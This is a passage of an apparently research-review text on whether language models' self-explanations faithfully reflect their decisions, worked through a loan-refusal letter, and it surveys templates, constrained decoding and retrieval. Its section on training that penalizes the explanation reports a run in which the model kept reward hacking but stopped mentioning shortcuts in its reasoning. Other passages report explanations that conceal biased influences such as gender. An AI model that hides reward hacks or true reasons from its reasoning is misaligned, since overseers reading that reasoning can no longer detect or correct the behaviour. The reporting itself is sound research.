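Most tests of the third question change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare that with the explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a model judges a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, before and after the word "secretly" is added. If the judgment changes, a faithful explanation of the new judgment should mention the secrecy. If the judgment stays the same, the explanation should not give the secrecy as a reason.

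Early studies used this logic to expose misleading explanations. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations could hide social bias. They took deliberately ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence about each, such as what the person was doing. Models sometimes made a biased choice and then used the added evidence to justify it. In other studies, researchers added a cue to the prompt that pushed the model toward one answer, then checked whether the explanation mentioned the cue.

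These tests are less useful for recent models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models follow such cues less often, which leaves fewer cases for testing whether their explanations mention the cue. It quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether reasoning was faithful.

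Matton and colleagues replaced the planted cue with a test of everything in the question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and skills.
2. It rewrites the question several times, each time removing or replacing one concept and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, with an explanation every time.
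4. The second model notes which concepts each explanation treats as influential.

The effect of a concept $C$ on the answers to question $x$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathbb C'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathbb C'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\big\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbb C'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the original value $c$ replaced by $c'$, and $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the replacement leaves the distribution unchanged and about 0.37, using natural logarithms, if it turns an even split between two answers into a 90–10 split.

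Matton and colleagues compare this effect with the share of explanations that name the concept as an influence. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across its concepts. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to mention the concepts that matter less. Because each question contains only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model to pool information across questions and make the estimates more stable.

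To illustrate what the method is designed to find, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

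The main experiments used 30 questions from the social-bias set and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to support a ranking, and all three models are now several generations old. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question concerned the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor using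 these explanations to check the answer would have looked at the wrong evidence.

Explanations can also score well despite a serious omission. In another question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had the largest effect on its answers. That effect was 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the men's wealth, but the explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time.

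The same question revealed a more benign omission. All three models nearly always answered that nobody could tell, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the rewritten question left out the men's wealth, both often picked the man who was asking for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth had apparently caused some of their caution, perhaps because developers train models to avoid harmful stereotypes.

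Such experiments can show that an explanation leaves out an influence, but not why. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that the model may not use the influence when it writes the explanation, or may use it without naming it. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity to distinguish the two, because more transcripts would not help.

### Asking what would reverse the answer

A refused loan applicant may care more about what would change the decision than about what produced it. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change, and a language model can write one about its own decision: "If you had asked for a 24-month loan, I would have approved it." The bank can test that claim by submitting the same application with a 24-month term in a new conversation.

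Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models, using small tables about income, house prices and heart disease. For the income table, a model had to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. It classified all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would reverse each answer. They then asked the model to name a change that would reverse its answer.

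When the prompt asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked (97% of the time on average for income), but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tables, but its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient one by an average of 16% of the table's full range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked what would put a house above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the table (five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases, which is correct but doesn't show the owner where the threshold lies.

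When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest changes that were too small. For income, the share of changes that worked fell to 36%. Across all models and tables, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9% without the request. In a loan letter, a change that is too large would mean advising the applicant to ask for almost nothing. If the change is too small, the applicant might reapply for a slightly shorter loan that the model would also refuse.

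Mayne, Kearns and colleagues ruled out unstable answers as a cause of the failures. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the failed changes failed under every wording. They also ruled out bad arithmetic, because o3 could pick the nearest of four cases with perfect accuracy.

The more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances competently but treated the decision as if some outside system were making it. Telling it to predict its own answer at each step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

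Larger models do better on an easier version of the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten open models edited movie reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classifications of them. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear relation between general ability and success, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest that Kalyvas and colleagues tested had one billion. Changing a few adjectives may also be enough to reverse a review's classification, whereas a model editing numbers has to find the threshold.

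### Predicting the next answer

The best evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from a test that asks less of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. They took real cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each with another real case that differed in at most two features. The model under test answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models, acting as observers, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

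$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG stands for *normalized simulatability gain*, and the two accuracies are the percentages of predictions that the observers get right. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so its NSG is 30%.

All 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scored above zero on 7,000 pairs of cases. Scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best model's explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. Allowing for this, Qwen3-32B could have reached 77.8%, but it scored 35.6%.

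Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps merely because it is sensible, regardless of who wrote it. They replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, own explanations scored 35.9% and borrowed ones 31.7%, and across the five families the borrowed explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit. An outsider who knew only the question and the answer could therefore have provided most of what an observer learns from a self-explanation.

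Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, so that swerving would kill the men, it chose to swerve.

That case resembles the hidden biases that Matton and colleagues found. The moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. But in the income data, misleading explanations became more common with changes in education and occupation, not with changes in race, sex or age. Those explanations seem to reflect the models' difficulty in describing how they used complicated features, rather than a hidden prejudice.

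The positive and negative results are compatible because the tests measure different things. For example, GPT-3.5 attributed its preference for the younger nurse to her problem-solving skills. That explanation might help an observer predict the model's choice if she lost those skills, which would raise the predictive score. It would mislead the same observer if the candidates swapped genders, the kind of change that Matton and colleagues make on purpose. Neither result would show whether the model could specify how much experience the older candidate needed to be chosen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

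The negative results matter more to a loan applicant. Explanations that improve predictions on average can help a bank understand its system, but the applicant has only one letter and cannot know whether its explanation is misleading.

### Whether changing the input is a fair test

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that perturbation tests, which alter an input and check how the output changes, do not suit self-explanations at all. The tests assume that a model which reasons in the same way gives the same answer, that it treats similar inputs similarly, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. Language models violate all three assumptions. They can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, a deleted comma can change the answer, and a model may still label a review as positive or negative after every opinion word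 is removed. Artificial edits can also produce odd text, and the model may react to the oddness itself.

Rastogi's control experiment supports part of this. With six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate's profile shifted the model's choice toward that candidate more when the model's explanation had criticized the profile than when it hadn't mentioned the candidate. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of editing a profile for the effect of supplying a fact.

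Assuming that concepts affect a decision independently can mislead even when the decision-maker is perfectly consistent. If a long term and a low balance are each enough for a refusal, correcting only one of them changes nothing, so a test that alters one concept at a time will wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

But most of these are objections to careless tests, and some studies were more careful. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues checked 50 wordings, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues used real cases that could differ in two features at once. The objections are also weak when the test is of a counterfactual claim. If a model writes that a 24-month loan would have been approved, a researcher can test that exact claim by submitting a 24-month application.

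Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, and want human decision-makers to treat them as arguments to weigh. This shifts attention from the third question to the second, which suits a doctor choosing between diagnoses but not someone who has already received a refusal. They also acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

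### What happens when training penalizes the explanation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. This makes it a more promising source of explanation than a justification added afterward. Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions when they gave observers the written reasoning instead of the explanation. The reasoning remains useful only as long as training gives the model no incentive to leave things out.

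Google encountered such an incentive by accident in a small training run, separate from any production model. The run penalized *reward hacks*, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also reached the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon.

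*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Anyone monitoring that first run by reading the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

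The run was small and concerned shortcuts rather than decisions about people, but a bank could create the same incentive. If it trains a model to avoid letters that give an applicant's age as a reason, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to stop mentioning age. Age could still affect the decision, but the letters would no longer show it.

### What a template can and cannot fix

A designer could instead restrict the form of the letter: "The main reason for this decision was ___. We would have approved the loan if ___." This gives every applicant a reason and a next step and keeps the model from adding unrelated advice, but it does not make the reason true. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues already required their models to return counterfactuals in a fixed format, with the permitted range of each feature in the prompt, and most of the supposedly smallest changes still failed.

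A fixed form can even make a self-explanation look better than it is. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues had models identify the main evidence for their classification and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. The required step made the explanations closer to what a person would find relevant but less accurate about what influenced the model's classification.

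In the earlier loan letter, a program could fill the slots from the explanation record. When a language model explains its own answer, the program can still copy the applicant's details from the application, which ensures those facts are stated correctly, and the bank can supply the lending rules that support a refusal. But there is no such source for the main reason, so a model that fills that slot is guessing why it gave its answer.

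The slot for the next step is easier to fill reliably because the bank can test which terms the model approves. A program can resubmit the application with progressively shorter terms, trying each several times because answers vary, and print the longest term that the model consistently approves. These results give the bank an explanation record for its language model, so the letter no longer depends on the model's explanation of its own decision. Without such tests, the letter should give the facts and rules that support the refusal, but not claim which of them decided it.

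## Writing explanations from templates and fixed slots

Once a bank has an explanation record, it can write the letter without a language model. People write a set of *frames*, which are sentences with blanks, and a program picks frames and fills the blanks from the record. Each feature needs at least two frames, one for each direction:

> The length of the loan you asked for ({months} months) raised it.

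> The length of the loan you asked for ({months} months) lowered it.

Here "it" is the estimated risk, which the fixed opening of the letter introduces.

### From the record to the letter

A simple program can produce the letter in four steps:

1. Select the features. Sort the contributions by size, ignoring the signs, and keep the three largest.
2. Choose a frame for each feature. The sign decides between "raised" and "lowered", and the rank decides where the sentence goes in the letter.
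3. Fill the slots with values from the application. If a value is missing, switch to a frame for that situation. If there is no such frame, stop and pass the case to a member of staff.
4. Join the sentences. Put them after the opening in order of rank, and add "also" where a sentence repeats the direction of the one before it.

For the constructed loan, the result is this letter:

> We have refused your loan application. Our model estimated your risk of default at 70%, compared with its average estimate of 30%. The three facts that moved your estimate the most all raised it. From largest effect to smallest, they were the length of the loan you asked for (48 months), your low checking balance, and the amount you asked for.

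The letter agrees with the record, but it reads like a form. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, describe the usual trade-off: careful templates can strictly guarantee against hallucination, but they take a lot of manual work, suit only one domain and may sound robotic. (Whether readers mind is a separate question.)

The savings entry, which ranks fourth, shows why missing values need their own frames. A frame that begins "Your lack of savings" would be false for applicants with savings the bank does not know about, while "We have no record of any savings, which lowered it" is true either way.

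A frame can also contain background that the record lacks. For example, a loan officer could add a sentence about why lenders consider long loans riskier, and that approved sentence would appear in every letter that gives a long loan as a reason. A language model writing freely would make up its own version each time.

With 20 features and two directions, people have to write 40 frames. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to pick three features in order, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of directions, so the 40 frames can produce 54,720 different letters before the program fills in any values. A loan officer and a lawyer can review 40 frames in a morning, but nobody could review every letter.

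Adapting the wording to different readers takes more work, because each frame needs several versions. With three reading levels and four languages, each frame has 12 versions, so 40 frames become 480. Anyone who corrects a mistake in one version has to check the other 11.

### What the frames guarantee

A template system can only produce statements that its frames allow, so a letter cannot cite an imaginary lending policy or give the applicant's health as a reason unless someone has written a frame that does so. But the letter can still be false or misleading, because any of the record, the rules and the frames can be wrong.

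If the record is wrong, the program copies the error, so the mislabeled savings codes in German Credit would go straight into the letters.

A wrong rule can do more damage than a poor language model. Suppose the bank replaces its model with one that predicts repayment instead of default. A plus sign now means that a factor raised the predicted chance of repayment, but the old program still prints that it raised the risk. Every reason in every letter is then backward, whereas even the least accurate language model in the audit of 2,000 narratives got most signs right.

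Omissions are harder to notice because everything in the letter is true. The constructed letter stops after three reasons, so the applicant never learns that the savings entry lowered the estimate. Raising the limit to four would fix this letter, but other cases need a different kind of frame. For the students in the audit whose three main features were all favorable, a template would explain the extra classes by listing three strengths, unless someone had written a frame about the school's low threshold.

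Finally, a frame can mislead even when the program uses it correctly. A SHAP value does not support the claim "A shorter loan would have lowered your risk," even though the claim seems to fit with the sentence about the 48-month term. If the frame includes that claim, everyone whose letter mentions a long loan will receive it.

Template errors are systematic, whereas a language model's errors vary from letter to letter. A single mistake in a template is therefore more harmful, but also easier to find and fix. A few test cases with known answers would expose an error such as reversed signs, and one correction would prevent it in every future letter.

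### Programs that language models write

People can write frames for 20 features, but the work becomes impractical when a system has to describe hundreds of kinds of facts. Language models can take over much of it and write the rules before any real case arrives. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, used them to write complete text generators as ordinary Python programs, which then run without a language model. (NLG stands for natural language generation.)

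The input to such a program is a set of facts in three parts, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland), and the output is a short text that states them. The middle part, called the *predicate*, has the same role as a feature's name in the loan record. Five software agents, most of them language models with a fixed role, build the program:

- The test engineer lists the predicates in the data and writes example inputs until at least three cover each predicate.
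- The software architect decides which functions the program needs.
- The software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
- The evaluator runs the program on the examples and asks a language model whether each text states all the facts and adds nothing.
- The code analyst examines the failures, then either returns particular functions to the engineer or asks the architect for a new design.

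The process ends when the program passes every test or the agents reach a limit on the number of rounds. It requires no human-written texts. Lango and Dušek used it on WebNLG, a standard collection of such facts, and got one program for each of 16 subject areas, averaging 168 lines.

Six language-technology experts then checked texts for 100 randomly chosen inputs. They compared texts produced by programs that GPT-4.1 had written with texts written directly by two language models: Llama 3.3 70B, which was prompted, and BART, a smaller and older model trained on human-written examples. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault. Minor hallucinations are slips such as a misspelled name, and major ones are claims the data do not support.

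| Writer | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Language faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs by GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| BART | 22 | 40 | 25 | 20 |

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. When Llama 3.3 checked the outputs for the whole test set, it flagged unsupported additions in 2.9% of the programs' texts and 4.4% of its own. Some of these flags may be mistakes, but Lango and Dušek warn that their programs can still produce false statements.

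The programs had a much bigger advantage on a test set in which the researchers had swapped names so that the facts contradicted what a language model would have learned. The judge found additions in 20.9% of Llama's texts and 6.9% of the programs'. When the facts were true or concerned invented people and places, Llama added slightly less than the programs did. Llama's behaviour on the swapped names resembles the way narratives reverse an unexpected sign. A program has no background knowledge except what its author put into the rules.

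The model that writes the program also matters. When Llama 3.3 wrote the programs, the judge found additions in 4.9% of the texts they produced on the standard test set, so these texts were no better than those Llama wrote directly.

On the standard test set, the judge rated 73.4% of the GPT-4.1 programs' texts and 75.2% of Llama's as grammatical. The gap was far wider on true facts from another collection, at 73.0% against 98.4%, partly because dates in that collection were in a different format, which made some programs fail. A bank could have the same problem if it changed the date format in its application form. Such failures are inconvenient, but a program that stops with an error does not send anyone a false reason.

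The programs wrote texts for the entire standard test set in 7 seconds on one ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. The programs were also easy to correct. Lango and Dušek showed two software engineers 25 texts, each with one word highlighted, and asked which line of code had produced it. The engineers always found the line, in 9.6 seconds on average. They also fixed all the omissions that the experts had found, nearly always in under five minutes each.

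An earlier system shows that rule-generated text can also contain hallucinations. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had Llama 3 70B write a short rule for each combination of predicates. In a human check of 75 examples, 13% of the rule system's texts contained major hallucinations, compared with 7% of the texts Llama 3 wrote directly and 33% of BART's. The difference between the rules and Llama 3 is about five texts, so it could be chance.

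Warczyński and colleagues suspect that the causes were mistakes in the rules and in the example texts, many of which came from a language model. A rule passed its test if its output was within a few characters of the example text. Suppose an example contained "the Austrian city of Vienna" when the data included only "Vienna". A rule that printed "the Austrian city of" before every birthplace would reproduce the example and pass. The later system avoided this problem by testing each text against the data.

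The earlier system was also too large for anyone to read, with more than 113,000 rules. The 16 later programs total about 2,700 lines, which a person can review. The two studies used different language models, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the better design.

### Letting a model choose the wording

The easiest way to make a template letter less stiff is to have a language model rephrase it. The letter already gives the direction of each feature in words, so the model should make fewer sign errors than when it has to infer direction from minus signs in the table. But its output is free text, without the template's guarantee. If the bank asks for a smoother version of "We have no record of any savings, which lowered it", the model might return "Your lack of savings did not help". If the new version fails a check, the bank can still send the original letter.

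A stricter method lets the model write the prose but not the data. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write texts with placeholders, each of which names a field in the data. A program then replaces each placeholder with the field's value. The researchers call the placeholders *symbolic references* because each one also records where a value came from. Readers can see the source by hovering over the value.

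The case for having templates, not the model, copy names and values used to be stronger. In *SPOR* (Xu and Wang, 2024), six models trained on WebNLG received inputs in which labels such as "Entity 1" replaced some of the names. None copied the labels correctly in more than 90% of cases, and most of the errors were omitted labels. Newer models copy better, as the high value accuracy in the audit of narratives shows.

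In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' tests on 20 summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of the models' placeholders pointed to the field that the context called for. Searching the finished text for matching values would have been correct only 35% to 46% of the time, because many players can have the same number of points.

Using placeholders sometimes made the output worse. Biographies with placeholders were about as good as ordinary ones when the prompt contained examples, but basketball summaries were usually a little worse by automatic measures. When the models had to use placeholders without seeing examples, GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers to questions about company finances fell from 94% to 66%, and GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%. A placeholder could also name a field that did not exist, in which case the program printed "undefined".

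In a test with 60 people, visible source links made checking about 20% faster. People who had the links found errors no more often than those who checked plain text, but they felt slightly more confident. Adding such links may therefore not help a bank's staff catch more mistakes.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a placeholder can still be false. A model could write this about the constructed loan:

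> Having {savings} counted against you.

The program fills the slot and prints "Having no known savings counted against you." The value is correct, but the direction is wrong. The models in the audit made far more mistakes with direction than with values, so placeholders for values alone would not have prevented most of the errors.

The bank could make the direction a slot as well:

> Having {savings} {savings_effect} your estimated risk.

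The program now fills in "lowered" from the record. It can also reject a draft that lacks the slots for a required feature, which prevents some omissions. The model still writes the rest of the sentence, so it could begin with "Unfortunately" or add an invented reason. Each extra slot removes another opportunity for error but makes the text more like a template.

### Restricting every word to a grammar

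A designer can also control the model while it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word piece). *Restricted decoding*, also called constrained decoding, blocks tokens that would break a set of rules called a grammar, so the model chooses only from the rest.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masking rule as

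$$P_C(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})=\frac{P(s_t\mid x,s_{<t})\,\mathbf 1[s_t\in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{s'\in V_C(s_{<t})}P(s'\mid x,s_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, $s_t$ is the next token, and $s_{<t}$ is the answer so far. $V_C(s_{<t})$ is the set of tokens the grammar allows next. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise, so blocked tokens get zero probability. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model originally gave to the allowed tokens, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

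Suppose the grammar for a loan letter requires the name of a feature followed by "raised" or "lowered", and the model has just written "no known savings". It gives "raised" a probability of 0.60, "lowered" 0.30 and all other tokens 0.10. The mask removes the other tokens, so $Z_t$ is 0.90. The probability of "lowered", the correct answer, rises to 0.30/0.90, or about 0.33, but the probability of "raised" rises to about 0.67. The sentence will have the right form, but it is twice as likely to be false as true.

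Nguyen and colleagues prove that, as in this example, masking never makes the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows that answer. Masking divides the probability of the complete correct answer by the product of the $Z_t$ along the way, and none of these factors can exceed 1.

A carelessly designed explanation grammar can easily break the second assumption. If the grammar requires every reason in a refusal letter to be something that counted against the applicant, it excludes the true explanation when the main features were all favorable. The model then has to produce a false reason, however accurately it has interpreted the record.

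A program can avoid this by building a new grammar for each case. For the constructed applicant, the grammar would allow only "lowered" after "no known savings", which makes a sign error impossible. Nguyen and colleagues call such a rule a *validity constraint* because it excludes answers already known to be wrong, while a *format constraint* controls only the structure. In their tests, validity constraints gave more consistent gains than format constraints, up to 17.4 percentage points. But since only one word is allowed at this point in the sentence, the mask has the same effect as choosing a frame from the record's sign.

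*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example of output with valid form but false content. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only described the required format, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With restricted decoding, every entry was again valid, but only 48.0% were correct. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which a calendar program would have accepted. Of the 104 wrong entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration.

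The size of this drop is puzzling given Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which implies that the mask should not make a model less accurate if its usual output already fits the grammar. The grammar may have blocked the model's usual layout, such as its spacing or field order, even though the finished entries passed the validity check. A bank that monitored only whether its output was valid would have missed the drop, because the validity score was perfect both times.

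### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

Ray's result is part of a dispute that began when Tam, Wu and colleagues published *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They gave models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B math problems and word puzzles, and asked for answers in either ordinary prose or JSON, a format of named fields that software can read. The models reasoned worse in JSON, and stricter format restrictions generally did more harm. On classification tasks, such as picking one of 49 diagnoses, a strict format did not hurt and sometimes helped.

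Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. On a puzzle that required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in its restricted output, so it had to answer before it had worked anything out. The same mistake would matter in a lending system where a language model makes the decision, because any reasons written after the decision field can only justify a decision already made.

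The study soon drew a rebuttal from .txt, a company that sells software for restricted decoding. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt showed that the comparison had used different prompts, and that one prompt for the restricted condition mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with restrictions than without them on all three reasoning tasks. The largest gain, from 73% to 77%, was on the puzzle with the names.

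The company had a commercial interest in this result, but an independent rerun confirmed it for Llama. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, then tried the same tasks on GPT-4o mini. Two showed little difference. On the third, tracking objects as people swapped them, accuracy was 95% in prose and 90% with restricted decoding. Adding three worked examples to the prompt widened the gap to 93% against 66%.

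These early studies often changed the prompt and the decoding method together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the two in *The Format Tax*. They tested six models with downloadable weights on questions in math, science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free prose, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when restricted decoding also enforced it. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the request for a format, which required the models to solve the problem and arrange the output at the same time.

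Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with eleven downloadable models. The models often reasoned worse inside JSON than in prose, but with the same prompt and format, restricted decoding matched or beat unrestricted decoding. Ray's result therefore looks like an exception that depends on a particular model and grammar. One of the small models Ray tested even became more accurate with restrictions.

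How much a fixed format hurts performance also depends on the model. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano failed badly when restricted decoding enforced formats other than JSON. Its accuracy on math problems fell by 59 percentage points in XML, another format for structured data. It sometimes filled the answer field with a phrase like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. An explanation system could similarly fill its reason field with text that doesn't give a reason.

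Formats can also make prose worse, and for a letter, that matters more than a drop in math scores. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, quality as scored by another language model fell by 5 to 16 percentage points. Removing the markup before scoring made little difference, so the writing itself was worse.

Most proposed remedies let the model think or write freely first and apply the format afterward. In Lee and colleagues' reasoning tests, having the model answer in prose and then convert its answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. This also recovered much of the lost writing quality, though it requires two runs of the model. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does the same in one run by starting the restrictions only when the model produces a token that marks the end of its reasoning.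 *CRANE* (2025) instead extends the grammar to allow reasoning, which raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on difficult logic and math tasks.

These remedies matter more when a language model has to evaluate the application itself than when a letter only puts a finished record into words. For such a letter, the program already has data on which features to mention and whether each one helped or hurt the application.

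Restricted decoding can also be slow. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), it made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on math problems. Restricting only the end of the output reduces the extra work, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests this added fewer than 15 tokens. A bank could let the model reason freely about an application and restrict only the fields that state its decision and reasons.

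## Grounding explanations in retrieved sources

The explanation record shows that a 48-month term raised the applicant's estimated risk, but not why a long loan would be risky. With retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds a passage about loan terms in the bank's documents, and the language model bases the reason on that passage instead of on its training data.

### From a query to a cited sentence

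Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method to give language models a store of facts that people could inspect and update. A system for the loan letter would work in five steps:

1. Form a query. A program turns an entry in the record into a question, such as "Why do longer loans carry more risk?"
2. Search the collection. The bank has already cut its lending documents into short passages, and the program scores each one against the query.
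3. Select the few passages with the highest scores.
4. Write. The language model receives these passages together with the record and the instructions.
5. Cite. The model ends each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it.

Lewis and colleagues used 21 million passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long. One neural network turned the query $x$ into a list of numbers, $\mathbf q(x)$, and another turned each passage $z$ into a list $\mathbf d(z)$. The better the two lists match, the more weight the passage gets:

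$$p(z\mid x)\propto \exp\bigl(\mathbf d(z)^{\top}\mathbf q(x)\bigr).$$

The probability that the system writes a text $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z),$$

where the sum covers the $k$ best-matching passages. The first factor is the weight of a passage, and the second is the probability that the language model writes $y$ after reading the query and that passage. In words, the chance of getting a particular text is an average over the selected passages, in which better matches count for more.

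Suppose the search gives a weight of 0.7 to a guideline on long loans and 0.3 to a page about early repayment. The model writes "longer loans default more often" with probability 0.9 after reading the guideline and 0.2 after reading the other page. The overall probability of the sentence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The model sometimes writes it after reading the unrelated page because it learned in training that long loans are risky.

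Current systems usually put all the selected passages into one prompt. Then $z$ stands for the whole set and the sum has a single term, so the generated text depends heavily on which passages the search returns.

Retrieval clearly improved factual accuracy even in 2020. Lewis and colleagues had people compare 452 pairs of quiz clues, one written with retrieval and one without. The evaluators judged the clue written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%.

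### What a guideline can support

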